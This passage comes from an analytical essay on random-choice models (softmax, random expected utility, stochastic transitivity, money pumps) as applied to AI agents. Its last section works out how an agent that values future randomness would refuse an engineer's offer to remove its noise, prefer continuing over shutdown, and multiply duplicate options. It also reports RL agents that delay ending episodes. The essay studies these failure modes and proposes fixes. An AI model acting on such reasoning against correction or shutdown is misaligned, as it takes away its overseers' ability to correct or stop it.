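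Someone who prefers the mixture itself should put all the weight on it the second time. If the first weights instead reflect a noisy preference for one lottery, the person should again put more than half the weight on the option that favours that lottery. Between 75 and 80 percent of the mixtures fit a noisy preference, and fewer than 15 percent fit a preference for mixtures.

This result makes people's mixing less of a problem for random expected utility, but we can't use it to determine whether the noise attaches to actions or outcomes. Suppose someone mixing two lotteries gives their favoured one 70 percent of the weight, and their weights match their choice probabilities. If they then mix the favoured lottery with that first mixture, random expected utility implies that they should give it 70 percent again, because it beats the mixture exactly when it beats the other lottery. Softmax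 implies about 56 percent, because the gap in expected utility is only three tenths as large. Both models pass Adeney's test, which requires only that the weight exceed half.

### Dominated options

One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each prize level, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a 50 percent chance of a prize dominates a 40 percent chance of the same prize. If the prize has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, softmax at τ = 1 picks the dominated lottery 47.5 percent of the time.

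Each such choice lowers the agent's expected utility by only 0.1, but the agent can make such choices very often. If the menu contains one certain prize and a hundred different lotteries that each give a 90 percent chance of that prize, a softmax agent chooses a dominated option 98.9 percent of the time.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid count respect for dominance as an advantage of random expected utility. This advantage holds only if every utility function the agent might draw increases with the size of the prize. Independent Gumbel shocks to outcomes don't ensure that. With A and B as before, the agent values B above A on 26.9 percent of occasions, and on those occasions it prefers a 40 percent chance of A to a 50 percent chance. Designers who want to rule this out have to restrict the randomness to matters on which more than one preference is sensible, such as how much risk to accept.

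People violate dominance too. Adeney cites an experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which people could mix two sums of money, and more than 70 percent of the mixtures gave the smaller sum some chance. Practice seems to reduce these violations. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 people choose from the same 15 menus of lotteries five times without feedback, and fewer violated dominance and independence by the end. This is some evidence that people regard these choices as mistakes, though about a fifth of the participants behaved as expected-utility maximizers throughout and had nothing to correct.

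### When more risk aversion means more gambling

A more risk-averse agent should gamble less, but *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) shows that with action shocks it may gamble more. The paper's example is a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The utility of m dollars is m^(1−ω)/(1 − ω), a standard formula in which a higher ω means more risk aversion. An agent that doesn't randomize takes the gamble if ω is below about 0.19 and the $5 if it is above.

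A softmax agent with τ = 1 takes the gamble 87 percent of the time at ω = 0 and 22 percent at ω = 0.75. But as ω rises further, the rate climbs again, to 33 percent at ω = 2 and 44 percent at ω = 5. High values of ω make the utilities of all the larger sums nearly equal, so the gap in expected utility shrinks towards zero and the choice depends mainly on the shocks.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither dominates the other. The result holds for any independent, identically distributed shocks with a continuous distribution, and for either of the two most common formulas for risk aversion. Larger stakes make the problem worse, because as the payoffs in the example grow, the turning point falls from 0.75 towards 0.19, the level at which the agent is indifferent.

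The problem arises because expected-utility theory doesn't fix a unit for utility. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten leaves its preferences between lotteries unchanged but makes its softmax choices less random. An analyst comparing the choices of two agents with different attitudes to risk therefore has to choose a common scale for their utilities. Wilcox proposed measuring each agent's utilities relative to the best and worst outcomes in the choice at hand. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this doesn't solve the problem when the lotteries involve more than three outcomes.

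They solve this by adding the shock to ω. The agent then gambles whenever ω plus the shock is below 0.19, so raising ω always makes gambling less likely. With a logistic shock of scale 1, the agent gambles 36 percent of the time at ω = 0.75 and 0.8 percent at ω = 5. This is a form of random expected utility, because every value of the shock gives a utility function on money.

The choice of model affects estimates from real data. For 253 people in an earlier experiment, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated an average ω of 0.66 with shocks to expected utility and 0.75 with shocks to ω. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Patience raises the same problem in theory, because a more impatient agent can become more likely to wait for a later bonus. In this data, though, their two estimates for patience were almost identical, 0.27 and 0.26.

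Raising ω to make a softmax agent more cautious could therefore make it gamble more often. An engineer also could not rank two agents by caution just from how often they gamble, because an agent with a fairly low ω and one with an ω of 2 can both gamble 33 percent of the time.

### Testing for the Allais paradox

The Allais paradox is a violation of the independence axiom. In one version, called the common ratio effect, people choose between a sure payment and a larger payment with probability p. They then choose between the same two payments with both probabilities multiplied by a common factor r. An expected-utility maximizer makes the same choice both times, but many people take the safer option the first time and the riskier one the second.

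Random choice can produce a common ratio effect even if the agent's base utility doesn't change. Suppose the safer option's expected utility is higher by 1, and r is 0.25. A softmax agent with τ = 1 chooses it 73.1 percent of the time at first and 56.2 percent after the reduction. An experimenter who tests whether the two percentages are equal will therefore find a common ratio effect. With outcome shocks, the two percentages are equal.

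In 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues cited this bias as a reason to stop testing the effect with pairs of choices. They instead asked participants what sure sum would be as good as each gamble, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the bias comes from the action-shock model, which they consider a questionable version of expected utility. They also show that action shocks, combined with suitable risk aversion, can produce any pair of average valuations, so a test that compares averages can't refute that model.

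They recommend checking whether the majority choice switches. Under softmax, the safer option's share can fall towards one half but can't cross it, because the option with the higher expected utility is more likely to be chosen in both choices. Random expected utility predicts no change in the shares, so a reversal of the majority counts against both models. In a survey of 143 experiments, 78 percent had reported results consistent with the common ratio effect, but by the majority test 41 percent show the effect and 7 percent show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each appears about 10 percent of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower figure partly to the choice of payments and probabilities, because many combinations give even a person prone to the effect little reason to switch.

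### Recovering utilities from lotteries

The previous section gave two different mixtures of rankings that produced the same choice probabilities on every menu. Lotteries remove this ambiguity if every preference the agent draws has the expected-utility form. Suppose the best of three prizes has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and the middle one has a random utility m between them. The agent chooses between the middle prize and a lottery that gives the best prize with probability t and otherwise the worst. It takes the lottery whenever m is below t, so how often it does so at each t reveals the whole distribution of m.

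With several middle prizes, choices between nearby lotteries reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the prizes' utilities. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives this short proof of a result that Gul and Pesendorfer had proved differently.

Lin also finds that the distribution of preferences remains unique if agents are disappointment-averse, meaning they give extra weight to outcomes worse than the lottery's overall value. It is no longer unique if the only requirement is that a mixture of two lotteries rank between them. If each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more.

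An analyst can recover the agent's utilities only by assuming something about the form of its preferences, and the choice data may not support that assumption. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, constructs a population in which nobody maximizes expected utility. Each person's indifference lines fan out from a point on a circle around the triangle of lotteries. The points are spread evenly around the circle, and the direction of preference is equally likely to be clockwise or anticlockwise. When the menu is three lotteries that form a triangle, the probability of choosing a given lottery is (1 − α/180)/2, where α is the angle at its corner in degrees. A population of expected-utility maximizers whose indifference lines point in all directions equally often would choose with the same probabilities.

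Records of which choices occur together on different menus can distinguish cases like these. Experimenters can't usually get these records from people, since a person's tastes may change between questions. An engineer can create the records for an AI that draws its shocks explicitly by rerunning the program on several menus with the same random numbers.

### Shocks as unmeasured features

Economists often interpret shocks as unmeasured features of the options, such as how crowded a bus is. A defender of softmax can say the same about gambles. Taking L might involve a delay that taking A doesn't, and "A after a delay" is a different outcome from "A at once". If the analyst adds L's shock to the utility of every outcome L might lead to, then L's expected utility is 0.5 plus the shock. The softmax agent again maximizes expected utility, with utilities defined on more detailed outcomes.

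An analyst can always do this, so being able to do it is no better evidence than Shah's utility functions over whole histories. It also makes expected utility uninformative about gambles, because once the outcomes of L differ from those of choosing A or B directly, how the agent values A and B no longer restricts how it values L.

The defence is more convincing if someone can identify the feature. A coding agent might choose between a quick test and a thorough one as the load on its servers varies. Its choices would look random to an analyst with no record of the load, although the agent was responding sensibly to real delays. Even then, softmax may not be the right model, because two tests that run on the same server share its delays, so their shocks would be correlated.

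Engineers can check for such features by repeating a decision with all the agent's inputs held fixed. If the server load explained the variation, the choices will stop varying. If a language model samples its next token by softmax, its choices will keep varying because the random number generator's output changes while the model's scores stay the same. That output is not a cost or benefit of either action, so the defence fails here.

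## Is an agent whose utility is redrawn at each choice rational, and can it be exploited?

Economists developed random utility models mostly to describe populations of people who each have consistent preferences. But Si points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) that a 60 percent share for one option fits equally well whether people have different fixed preferences or each person's choices vary. An agent that redraws its shocks before every choice lacks the consistency of people with fixed preferences, since it acts on one ranking now and possibly on the opposite one a moment later.

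Two common ways to judge a single random chooser are to look for order in its choice probabilities and to look for trades that leave it worse off.

### Stochastic transitivity

Someone who prefers a to b and b to c should prefer a to c. The nearest counterpart for random choice is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that an agent who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also choose a over c at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability of choosing a over c to be at least as high as the higher of the other two probabilities.

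A random utility model can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. An agent that draws one of the rankings abc, bca and cab with equal probability, like the earlier three-person committee, chooses a over b and b over c two thirds of the time, but a over c only one third of the time. Its most frequent choices therefore form a cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a), even though every ranking it draws is transitive.

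Independent-shock models can't produce cyclic choice probabilities, in which a is usually chosen over b, b over c, and c over a. In these models the probability of choosing x over y depends only on u(x) − u(y). It is one half when the utilities are equal and never falls as the difference grows. If a is at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, then the gap between a and c is at least as large as either of the other gaps. The probability of choosing a over c is therefore at least as high as that of choosing a over b or b over c, a property called strong stochastic transitivity. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at τ = 1, softmax gives 0.731 for each neighbouring pair and 0.881 for the best against the worst. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that such models implicitly assume transitivity. An engineer who fits softmax to a language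 model's choices will therefore get a transitive description even if the choices are cyclic.

People's pooled choices often break the strong form. In snack-food data that Si reanalyses, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61 percent, where the strong form requires at least 84. The participants could all have been consistent, because Si reproduces the three figures with four groups of people who never randomize. The largest group (58 percent) ranks KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last. But no mixture of consistent people could produce figures of 90, 90 and 60 percent. The probabilities of choosing KitKat over M&M's, M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and Fruit Snacks over KitKat would then be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, which add up to 2.2, and McFadden and Richter's condition allows at most 2.

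It is also doubtful that a rational agent must satisfy the strong form. Ok and Tserenjigmid borrow an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which someone torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome tosses a coin. If the Paris trip becomes a dollar cheaper, this person always takes the cheaper Paris trip over the full-price one, but still tosses a coin between the cheaper Paris trip and Rome. This behavior violates the strong form but seems sensible. A softmax agent can't behave this way, because if a dollar makes it nearly certain to choose the cheaper Paris trip over the full-price one, it must also be nearly certain to choose the cheaper Paris trip over Rome.

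### Scoring a random chooser

Ok and Tserenjigmid's test, described in the first section, is to keep the options whose probability is at least a fraction λ of the highest and check whether one preference explains them. Their index of rationality is the share of λ values between 0 and 1 at which the agent passes. Softmax passes at every λ, so it scores 1, the maximum.

Their politician, who is half republican and half socialist, can score 0 if there is also a centrist policy that both selves rank second. The politician never picks the centrist policy when all three policies are available, but picks it half the time when it is offered with only one of the others. So at every λ, the centrist policy is good enough to keep against either rival alone but not against both together, a pattern that no preference can produce. If the politician were a republican 90 percent of the time, the score would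 rise to 0.89. Two rankings cause this problem only if they put some three options in exactly opposite orders.

By the same definitions, the agent that draws abc, bca or cab scores 0.5. It is odd that this agent, whose usual choices form a cycle, scores higher than the politician. The index also behaves strangely for a system that takes the best of three options except when it explores by choosing uniformly. The score falls from 1 to about 0.90 as exploration rises to 70 percent of choices, then rises back to 1 when the system only explores. Uniform choice scores 1 because an indifferent agent might choose that way, but an engineer who knows that the options differ in value would not consider a system that only explores an improvement.

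Ok and Tserenjigmid also scored 26 people who had chosen repeatedly between pairs of five gambles, seeing each pair 20 times. Nine people scored 1. Sixteen fit some random utility model, and four of those sixteen violated even weak transitivity, so the circular pattern also appears in real people's choices. Some of it may be due to chance, though, because they ignored sampling error. Someone with no preference between two gambles has about a one in four chance of picking a given one at least 12 times out of 20.

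In a larger experiment, with 144 people and 79 pairs, 122 people scored 0 and only one scored 1. Most of the 122 rarely randomized. A single cycle of choices made with certainty is enough for a score of 0, and more pairs create more chances for such a cycle.

### Orderly data from inconsistent choosers

*Irrational Random Utility Models*, by Caliari and Petri, shows that a group's choices can fit a random utility model even if no one in the group chooses consistently. Suppose half the diners at a restaurant rank chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs last, and the other half rank steak first, chicken second and frogs' legs last. Chicken and steak then sell equally well whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu. Sales would be exactly the same if half the diners chose chicken over steak but switched to steak when frogs' legs were also on the menu, while the other half switched from steak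 to chicken. All of these diners are inconsistent, because adding a dish they never want changes their choice between the other two.

A small change in the first crowd would make this imitation impossible. If that crowd had split 51 to 49 in favour of chicken, at least 2 percent of any crowd with the same sales figures would have to be consistent diners who rank chicken first. In general, Caliari and Petri find that a crowd of inconsistent people can imitate a crowd of consistent ones only if the consistent people's rankings differ enough from each other.

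Softmax probabilities are always compatible with a population that includes some inconsistent choosers. Suppose three options have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and τ = 1. Anyone who picks the best option from every menu that contains it is consistent, whichever of the other two they prefer, so an inconsistent chooser must pass over the best option at least once. The probabilities of passing over it are 0.335 on the full menu, 0.269 against the middle option and 0.119 against the worst. These add up to 0.723, so at most 72.3 percent of choosers can be inconsistent, and by Caliari and Petri's theorem some population reaches that limit. If all three utilities were within about 0.69τ of each other, every chooser could be inconsistent.

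The same thing can happen inside one machine. If the interval program from the second section used the same random number on every menu, with these three options listed from best to worst, its choices would fit no ranking on 24.5 percent of draws of that number, although its overall frequencies would be exactly softmax.

Failing the test can be just as misleading. Suppose 98 percent of diners choose chicken over steak, 99 percent choose chicken when frogs' legs are added to the menu, and nobody orders frogs' legs. This violates regularity, so no random utility model fits. But at least 97 percent of these diners must have chosen chicken both times, and their choices are consistent.

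### Money pumps

The other way to judge a random chooser is to see whether someone can exploit its choices to take its money. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean charges $20 for each switch to a contract the academic prefers. After three switches, the academic is back at the original contract and has lost $60.

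An academic who knew the dean's plan would stop after the first switch, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for a payment to settle on the full professorship. An academic who refuses will be offered the associate post, and one who refuses that too will be offered the assistant post. The academic expects to prefer the assistant post to the full one at the last step, and therefore to accept the associate post at the step before rather than end up with the assistant one. So the choice at the start is between paying for the full professorship and ending up with the associate one. The academic pays, although refusing every offer would have kept the full professorship for free.

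Gustafsson's argument assumes that preferences stay the same throughout. An agent with redrawn shocks doesn't meet that condition, and because each of its rankings is free of cycles, the argument doesn't show any of them to be irrational. Its choices over time can still form a cycle. *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2011) studies an agent that samples each option's value afresh for every comparison, and proves that its choices among three options form a cycle with probability at most 8/27, or about 30 percent. For softmax, the maximum is 25 percent, when all three options are tied. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at τ = 1, the probability is 12.7 percent. Softmax is also equally likely to cycle in either direction, so an exploiter can't tell which way to lead it.

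An agent can lose even if its preferences are not circular. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a trader called Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, a loss of three apples. If her taste for oranges had changed between trades, each trade could have been the best available to her at the time.

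That essay presents such examples as part of a large family of coherence theorems. None of the theorems usually cited shows that a capable agent must either maximize expected utility or throw away something it wants, though many people in AI safety have concluded this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), but their theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments are meant to support the four conditions, but they need further assumptions about how the agent plans.

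Completeness is the easiest condition to doubt. It requires an agent either to prefer one of two options or to be indifferent between them, and an indifferent agent takes whichever option is slightly improved. A traveller who is torn between Paris and Rome, and still torn when the Paris ticket is a dollar cheaper, isn't indifferent. Suppose this traveller holds the cheaper Paris ticket and can swap it for a Rome ticket, then swap that for a full-price Paris ticket. A traveller who tosses a coin at each step ends up with the full-price Paris ticket a quarter of the time, a dollar worse off. *Randomization vs. selection* concludes more generally that always randomizing between options one can't compare can lead to a money pump, and that deliberately selecting one avoids it.

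The traveller could also keep tossing coins but refuse anything worse than an option already turned down. This rule prevents the loss and, if the traveller knows the offers in advance, never requires acting against a preference. Gustafsson excludes it by assuming that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. The dispute over completeness largely depends on whether that assumption is correct.

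None of this protects a softmax agent from exploitation. Each draw of its utility gives it a complete ranking of the options, and taking a dollar off an option's price always changes the probability that the agent chooses it. The agent also ignores which options it has already turned down, and if designers made it take those options into account, its choices would no longer follow softmax.

### A thousand offers to swap

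Suppose an agent owns one of two goods with equal base utility, and a trader repeatedly offers to swap it for the other for a fee worth 0.1 units of utility. The agent uses softmax at τ = 1 and draws new shocks for each offer, so it accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.1)) ≈ 0.475. Over 1,000 offers, it swaps about 475 times and pays fees worth about 47.5 units. Judged by base utility, the fees are a pure loss, because the good it ends up with is no better than the one it started with.

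A trader who knew the temperature could take more by setting the fee at about 1.28. A higher fee earns more per swap, but the agent accepts it less often. The agent accepts a fee of 1.28 about 22 percent of the time, so the trader collects about 278 over 1,000 offers. This is the limit of 0.28τ per choice from the first section, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would reduce the maximum to about 28.

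Now suppose that the agent enjoys whatever it holds after each offer, and that the shock is part of the enjoyment. With shocks that average zero, the log-sum formula gives each offer an average value of

ln(1 + exp(−0.1)) = 0.644,

after the fee. An agent that always refuses gets an average of zero. Over 1,000 offers, the swapping agent comes out ahead by 644, and the trader has sold it variety at a very good price. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a human example. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up in the same place, but the airline hasn't pumped anyone who wanted to see Paris for a while.

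### How long a shock lasts

That favourable verdict depends on the agent enjoying each good while the shock in its favour lasts. Suppose instead that the goods are two bottles of wine, and the agent will open the one it holds after the last offer. Then only the last pair of shocks affects what it enjoys. The first 999 offers cost it about 47.5 with no benefit, and the last is worth 0.644, for a total of about −46.8. An agent that ignored the first 999 offers and followed its shocks on the last would finish with 0.644. So even if every shock is a genuine preference while it lasts, the swapping agent does worse by its own standards, because it pays to satisfy preferences that will be gone before it opens the bottle.

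An agent could instead draw one shock for each good before the first offer and keep those shocks for every later offer. It swaps at the first offer if the other good's shock is higher by more than 0.1, which has probability 0.475, and it never swaps back. Its fees over 1,000 offers average 0.0475 and can't exceed 0.1. This agent is an ordinary deterministic maximizer whose tastes an observer doesn't know in advance. A thousand such agents, each with its own shocks, would accept the first offer at the softmax rate, as would a crowd of people with fixed but different tastes.

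An engineer can't tell the two kinds of agent apart from one offer, because both accept it 47.5 percent of the time. Offering the reverse swap to the agents that accepted does separate them, because those with persistent shocks all refuse, while those with redrawn shocks again accept 47.5 percent of the time. In an intermediate case, where a pair of shocks lasted for ten offers on average, the agent would form a new ranking about 100 times in 1,000 offers and pay about 4.75.

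Designers could make shocks persistent by storing one for each option, which would stop the trader but also change how risk is spread across copies of an agent. The earlier agent picks a harmful action five units below the best one in 0.67 percent of choices. With redrawn shocks, 99.9 percent of copies do harm at least once in 1,000 choices. With persistent shocks, 99.3 percent never do harm, and the rest do it every time. The expected number of harmful choices is about 6.7 per copy in both cases, but tests would quickly reveal which of the persistent copies are dangerous.

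### Preference or mistake?

The redrawing agent gained 644 if its shocks are part of what it wants at that moment (the preference reading), and lost 47.5 if they are mistakes in pursuing its base utility (the error reading). Economists face the same question about people. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes one common approach that treats preferences as random, so that each choice reveals a preference, and another that treats preferences as stable even though choices vary.

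For people, a simple version of the view that variation in choice is error looks doubtful. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) had participants choose repeatedly between the same pairs of lotteries. Neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained why their choices varied. Participants randomized more systematically when salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, favored different options. This suggests that people are responding to a real conflict rather than just making mistakes. The finding has little bearing on a program whose variation comes from a random number generator.

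The agent accepts 47.5 percent of offers on both readings, so its choices alone can't decide between them. Grace argues that coherence depends on an agent's internal workings as well as its behavior. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. If the assistant actually weighs money against better memberships, and does so inconsistently, it has a reason to change, even though an observer can always suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence.

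The simplest softmax agent is a program that computes a score for each option and then samples, and nothing in it registers a benefit from the shocks. The 644 units appear only in the analyst's calculation, while the fees lower the program's own scores for swapping. The error reading therefore fits such a program better, although "mistake" is a strong word for randomness that its designers added on purpose. The preference reading would need further evidence, such as a system that stores its momentary valuations and uses them to plan.

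When an agent trades on someone else's behalf, the owner loses the 47.5 however this question is answered, because the owner doesn't share the agent's utility shocks. Grace notes that an assistant's makers and users have an incentive to correct such waste, whether or not the assistant would correct it itself.

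## Would a softmax agent keep its randomness and seek more options?

On any single choice, the preference reading and the error reading predict the same probabilities. Their predictions can differ when the choice concerns the agent's own later choices, because the agent must then value shocks it has not yet received. The figures below are illustrative calculations from the formulas, except those attributed to a named experiment.

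### An offer to remove the noise

Suppose a softmax agent with τ = 1 will soon choose between options with base utilities of 1 and 0, and an engineer offers to change its program so that it always takes the first. On the error reading, only base utility counts. Accepting the offer raises the agent's expected base utility from 0.731 to 1, a gain of 0.269.

On the preference reading, the shocks also count toward the agent's utility. With standard Gumbel shocks, keeping the randomness gives an expected utility of the log-sum plus 0.577, or 1.313 + 0.577 = 1.890. Committing to the first option in advance gives its base utility plus its average shock, or 1 + 0.577 = 1.577. The agent would lose 0.313 by committing, so it should refuse to. Shifting the shocks to average zero lowers both figures by 0.577 and leaves the loss the same. The remaining calculations use these shifted shocks.

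A softmax agent also chooses at random whether to accept the offer. It accepts 57 percent of the time on the error reading and 42 percent on the preference reading, a small difference. But if the change covered a hundred such choices, the utility gaps between accepting and refusing would grow to 26.9 and 31.3, and the agent would almost certainly accept on the error reading and refuse on the preference reading.

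Critics who doubt that a capable agent would keep randomizing are right if the agent's shocks are mistakes. But an agent that wants what its shocks favour has a reason to protect its randomness if those shocks are still to come. If it already knows the shocks and they will last, it can commit to the best option and lose nothing.

### Harold Zurcher's engines

Economists faced this problem when they began to model people who plan ahead. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, though if mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage.

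The usual remedy was to add a random error to the predicted decision. Rust rejected this as internally inconsistent, because it meant assuming in the model that Zurcher follows the best policy and in the statistics that he randomly departs from it. Rust instead treated the error as something Zurcher could observe but the economist could not, perhaps an odd noise from the engine.

Someone who will learn something useful next month benefits from being free to act on it, and a good planner counts that benefit now. In Rust's model, the value of an action a is

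Q(a) = r(a) + γ × (average over possible next menus of τ ln Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)),

where r(a) is the immediate base utility, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the actions b on the next menu. The agent adds a shock to each Q(a) and takes the largest total, so it chooses by softmax over the Q values. Economists call this dynamic logit. It assumes that each month's shocks are new and that earlier shocks reveal nothing about them once the mileage is known, which Rust admits is a strong assumption.

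Under dynamic logit, an agent is less likely to avoid a harm the further away it is. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, point out that discounting shrinks the differences between delayed outcomes, while the shock to today's action stays the same size. Suppose one action is five units worse than its alternative, and τ = 1. If the harm is immediate, the agent picks the worse action 0.67 percent of the time. If the harm comes 50 steps later and γ = 0.9, discounting reduces the gap to 0.026, and the agent picks the worse action 49.4 percent of the time.

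### The same values from a bonus for entropy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn reward. An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far may never discover a better one. Some designers therefore use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains the agent toward a soft-optimal policy by adding the entropy bonus to its reward at every step. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that this method produces exactly the Q values and choice probabilities of dynamic logit. The results match because the entropy bonus equals the chosen option's average shock, as it does in a single choice.

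In dynamic logit, however, the extra term represents benefits that the agent sees and the analyst does not, whereas in maximum-entropy learning it represents a direct preference for randomizing. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why a person would care about the entropy of their own policy, but a designer can build that preference into a machine's objective. The machine would then also refuse the engineer's offer, because always taking the first option scores 1 and softmax scores 1.313.

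### Shutdown against ten ways to continue

A menu with one option of utility 0 has a log-sum of 0. A menu with ten such options has a log-sum of ln 10, or about 2.303, when τ = 1, although none is better than the single option.

Now let an agent choose between shutdown, worth 0, and continuing to a menu of ten options that are also worth 0 each. If it values the later menu by its log-sum, with no discounting, it continues with probability

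exp(2.303) / (exp(2.303) + exp(0)) = 10/11 = 0.909.

An agent that puts no value on later shocks continues half the time. For an agent that does value them, the ten future options have the same effect as ten extra options on the present menu. With three such menus in a row, there would be a thousand ways to continue and one way to shut down, so this agent would continue with probability 0.999.

Lowering the temperature does not make the agent less likely to continue in this example. The later menu is worth τ ln 10, and softmax divides that by τ, so the probability of continuing is 0.909 at every temperature. Lowering the temperature does reduce this probability when continuing lowers utility. If each of the ten options has utility −1, the agent still continues 79 percent of the time at τ = 1, but only about once in 2,200 choices at τ = 0.1.

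The agent's base utility does not favour staying on. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) studies the extreme case, in which agents have no outside reward and seek only variety in their future actions and states. These agents avoid "death" states, where they can only stay put, and the paper calls this an implicit "survival instinct". *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also reports that the maximum occupancy principle leads to life-preserving behaviour.

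### Agents that put off finishing

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, found the same tendency in trained agents. Their simplest task is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 reward for every step, and ends the episode by reaching the right end. They trained it with soft actor-critic, a popular maximum-entropy method, with the entropy weight fixed at 0.2. Acting at random earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so each further step gave a net reward of about 0.09, while finishing gave no reward. The agent made hardly any progress. In a version of the task that never ends, the same method reached the right-hand position and stayed there, which suggests that the ending caused the failure.

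In a second task, a simulated two-legged robot received a reward for walking forward and a penalty of 100 for falling. One robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, where it could collect entropy bonuses until time ran out. The training method gradually lowers the bonus, but the robot had still not fully recovered by two million steps, when the bonus had become very small.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts the average bonus, so that continuing brings no net gain. The other keeps the entropy term when the agent chooses its current action but omits it when the agent estimates the value of future positions. Both versions solved the chain task. The second did at least as well as ordinary soft actor-critic across a large set of control tasks, so using it seems to sacrifice little performance.

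This is good evidence that the problem comes from counting future randomness as a benefit, since the repaired agents still randomize. It is weaker evidence about shutdown, because nobody told these agents to stop and episodes ended only as part of the task.

The direction of the effect can also depend on units. The actions in the chain task were numbers between −1 and 1, and a uniform choice among them has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. If the range were −0.25 to 0.25, the entropy would be ln 0.5 = −0.69, and each random step would bring a penalty instead of a bonus. Yu and colleagues note that an agent penalized this way tends to end its task too early.

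### Ten copies of one button

The log-sum is still 2.303 if the ten ways to continue are identical, such as ten buttons that start the same program. In the red bus and blue bus example, duplicates distorted the choice from a single menu. Here they also make the menu more attractive before the agent chooses from it, so the agent would choose a room with ten identical buttons over a room with one by odds of 10 to 1. A coding agent that valued its future this way could raise that value by saving ten copies of a tool it already has.

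It is hard to believe that two buttons wired to the same program each bring their own shock, and so a real chance of something better, though a defender of the preference reading could argue this. If the shocks belonged to outcomes instead of actions, all the copies would share one shock, and extra copies would add no value.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor tested the effect of duplicate actions in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent starts in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top left within 100 steps. It can move up, down, left or right, but the list of actions repeats "right" n times. With 35 repeats, an agent that chooses uniformly from the list moves right 92 percent of the time. As n grew, the agent trained with soft actor-critic failed to reach the goal and stayed close to its starting point.

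Their remedy rewards variety in the next state rather than in the action. In an environment without chance, this amounts to treating all actions that lead to the same state as one. The agent finds these actions by learning to guess which ones could have caused each change of state. This agent reached the goal. On simulated robots, the remedy helped considerably when reward came only after the robot had travelled a certain distance, but made little difference when reward was steady.

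The chain task has a milder form of the same flaw. Nine tenths of the numbers the agent could pick meant "left", so an agent that always moved right had to pick from a narrow range and lost most of its entropy.

### Charging for the size of the menu

Fudenberg and Strzalecki keep the softmax formula and change what a future menu is worth. In their model, a menu with n options has the value

ln Σ exp(u(y)) − κ ln n,

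with τ = 1. The number κ measures how much the agent dislikes large menus. At κ = 0 this is dynamic logit, and every added option raises the menu's value, however bad the option is. At κ = 1, ten options of utility 0 are worth exactly as much as one, and the agent in the shutdown example continues half the time. It continues 76 percent of the time at κ = 0.5 and 9 percent at κ = 2.

The penalty is the same whichever option the agent takes, so it never affects the choice from the final menu. One-off choices therefore provide no information about κ, however many are observed. The logarithm comes from assuming, roughly, that the agent's attitude to duplicating every option on a menu does not depend on which options are on it or how many there are.

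An agent with κ = 1 wants to add an option only if it would choose that option more often than a uniform chooser would. Fudenberg and Strzalecki call such an agent error-averse. On one interpretation, choosing uniformly takes no attention, while steering towards better options takes attention that reduces the agent's utility. With utilities of 1 and 0, the agent gets 0.731 in base utility and loses 0.111 to attention, which leaves 0.620. A menu with only the better option is worth 1, so this agent would accept the engineer's offer.

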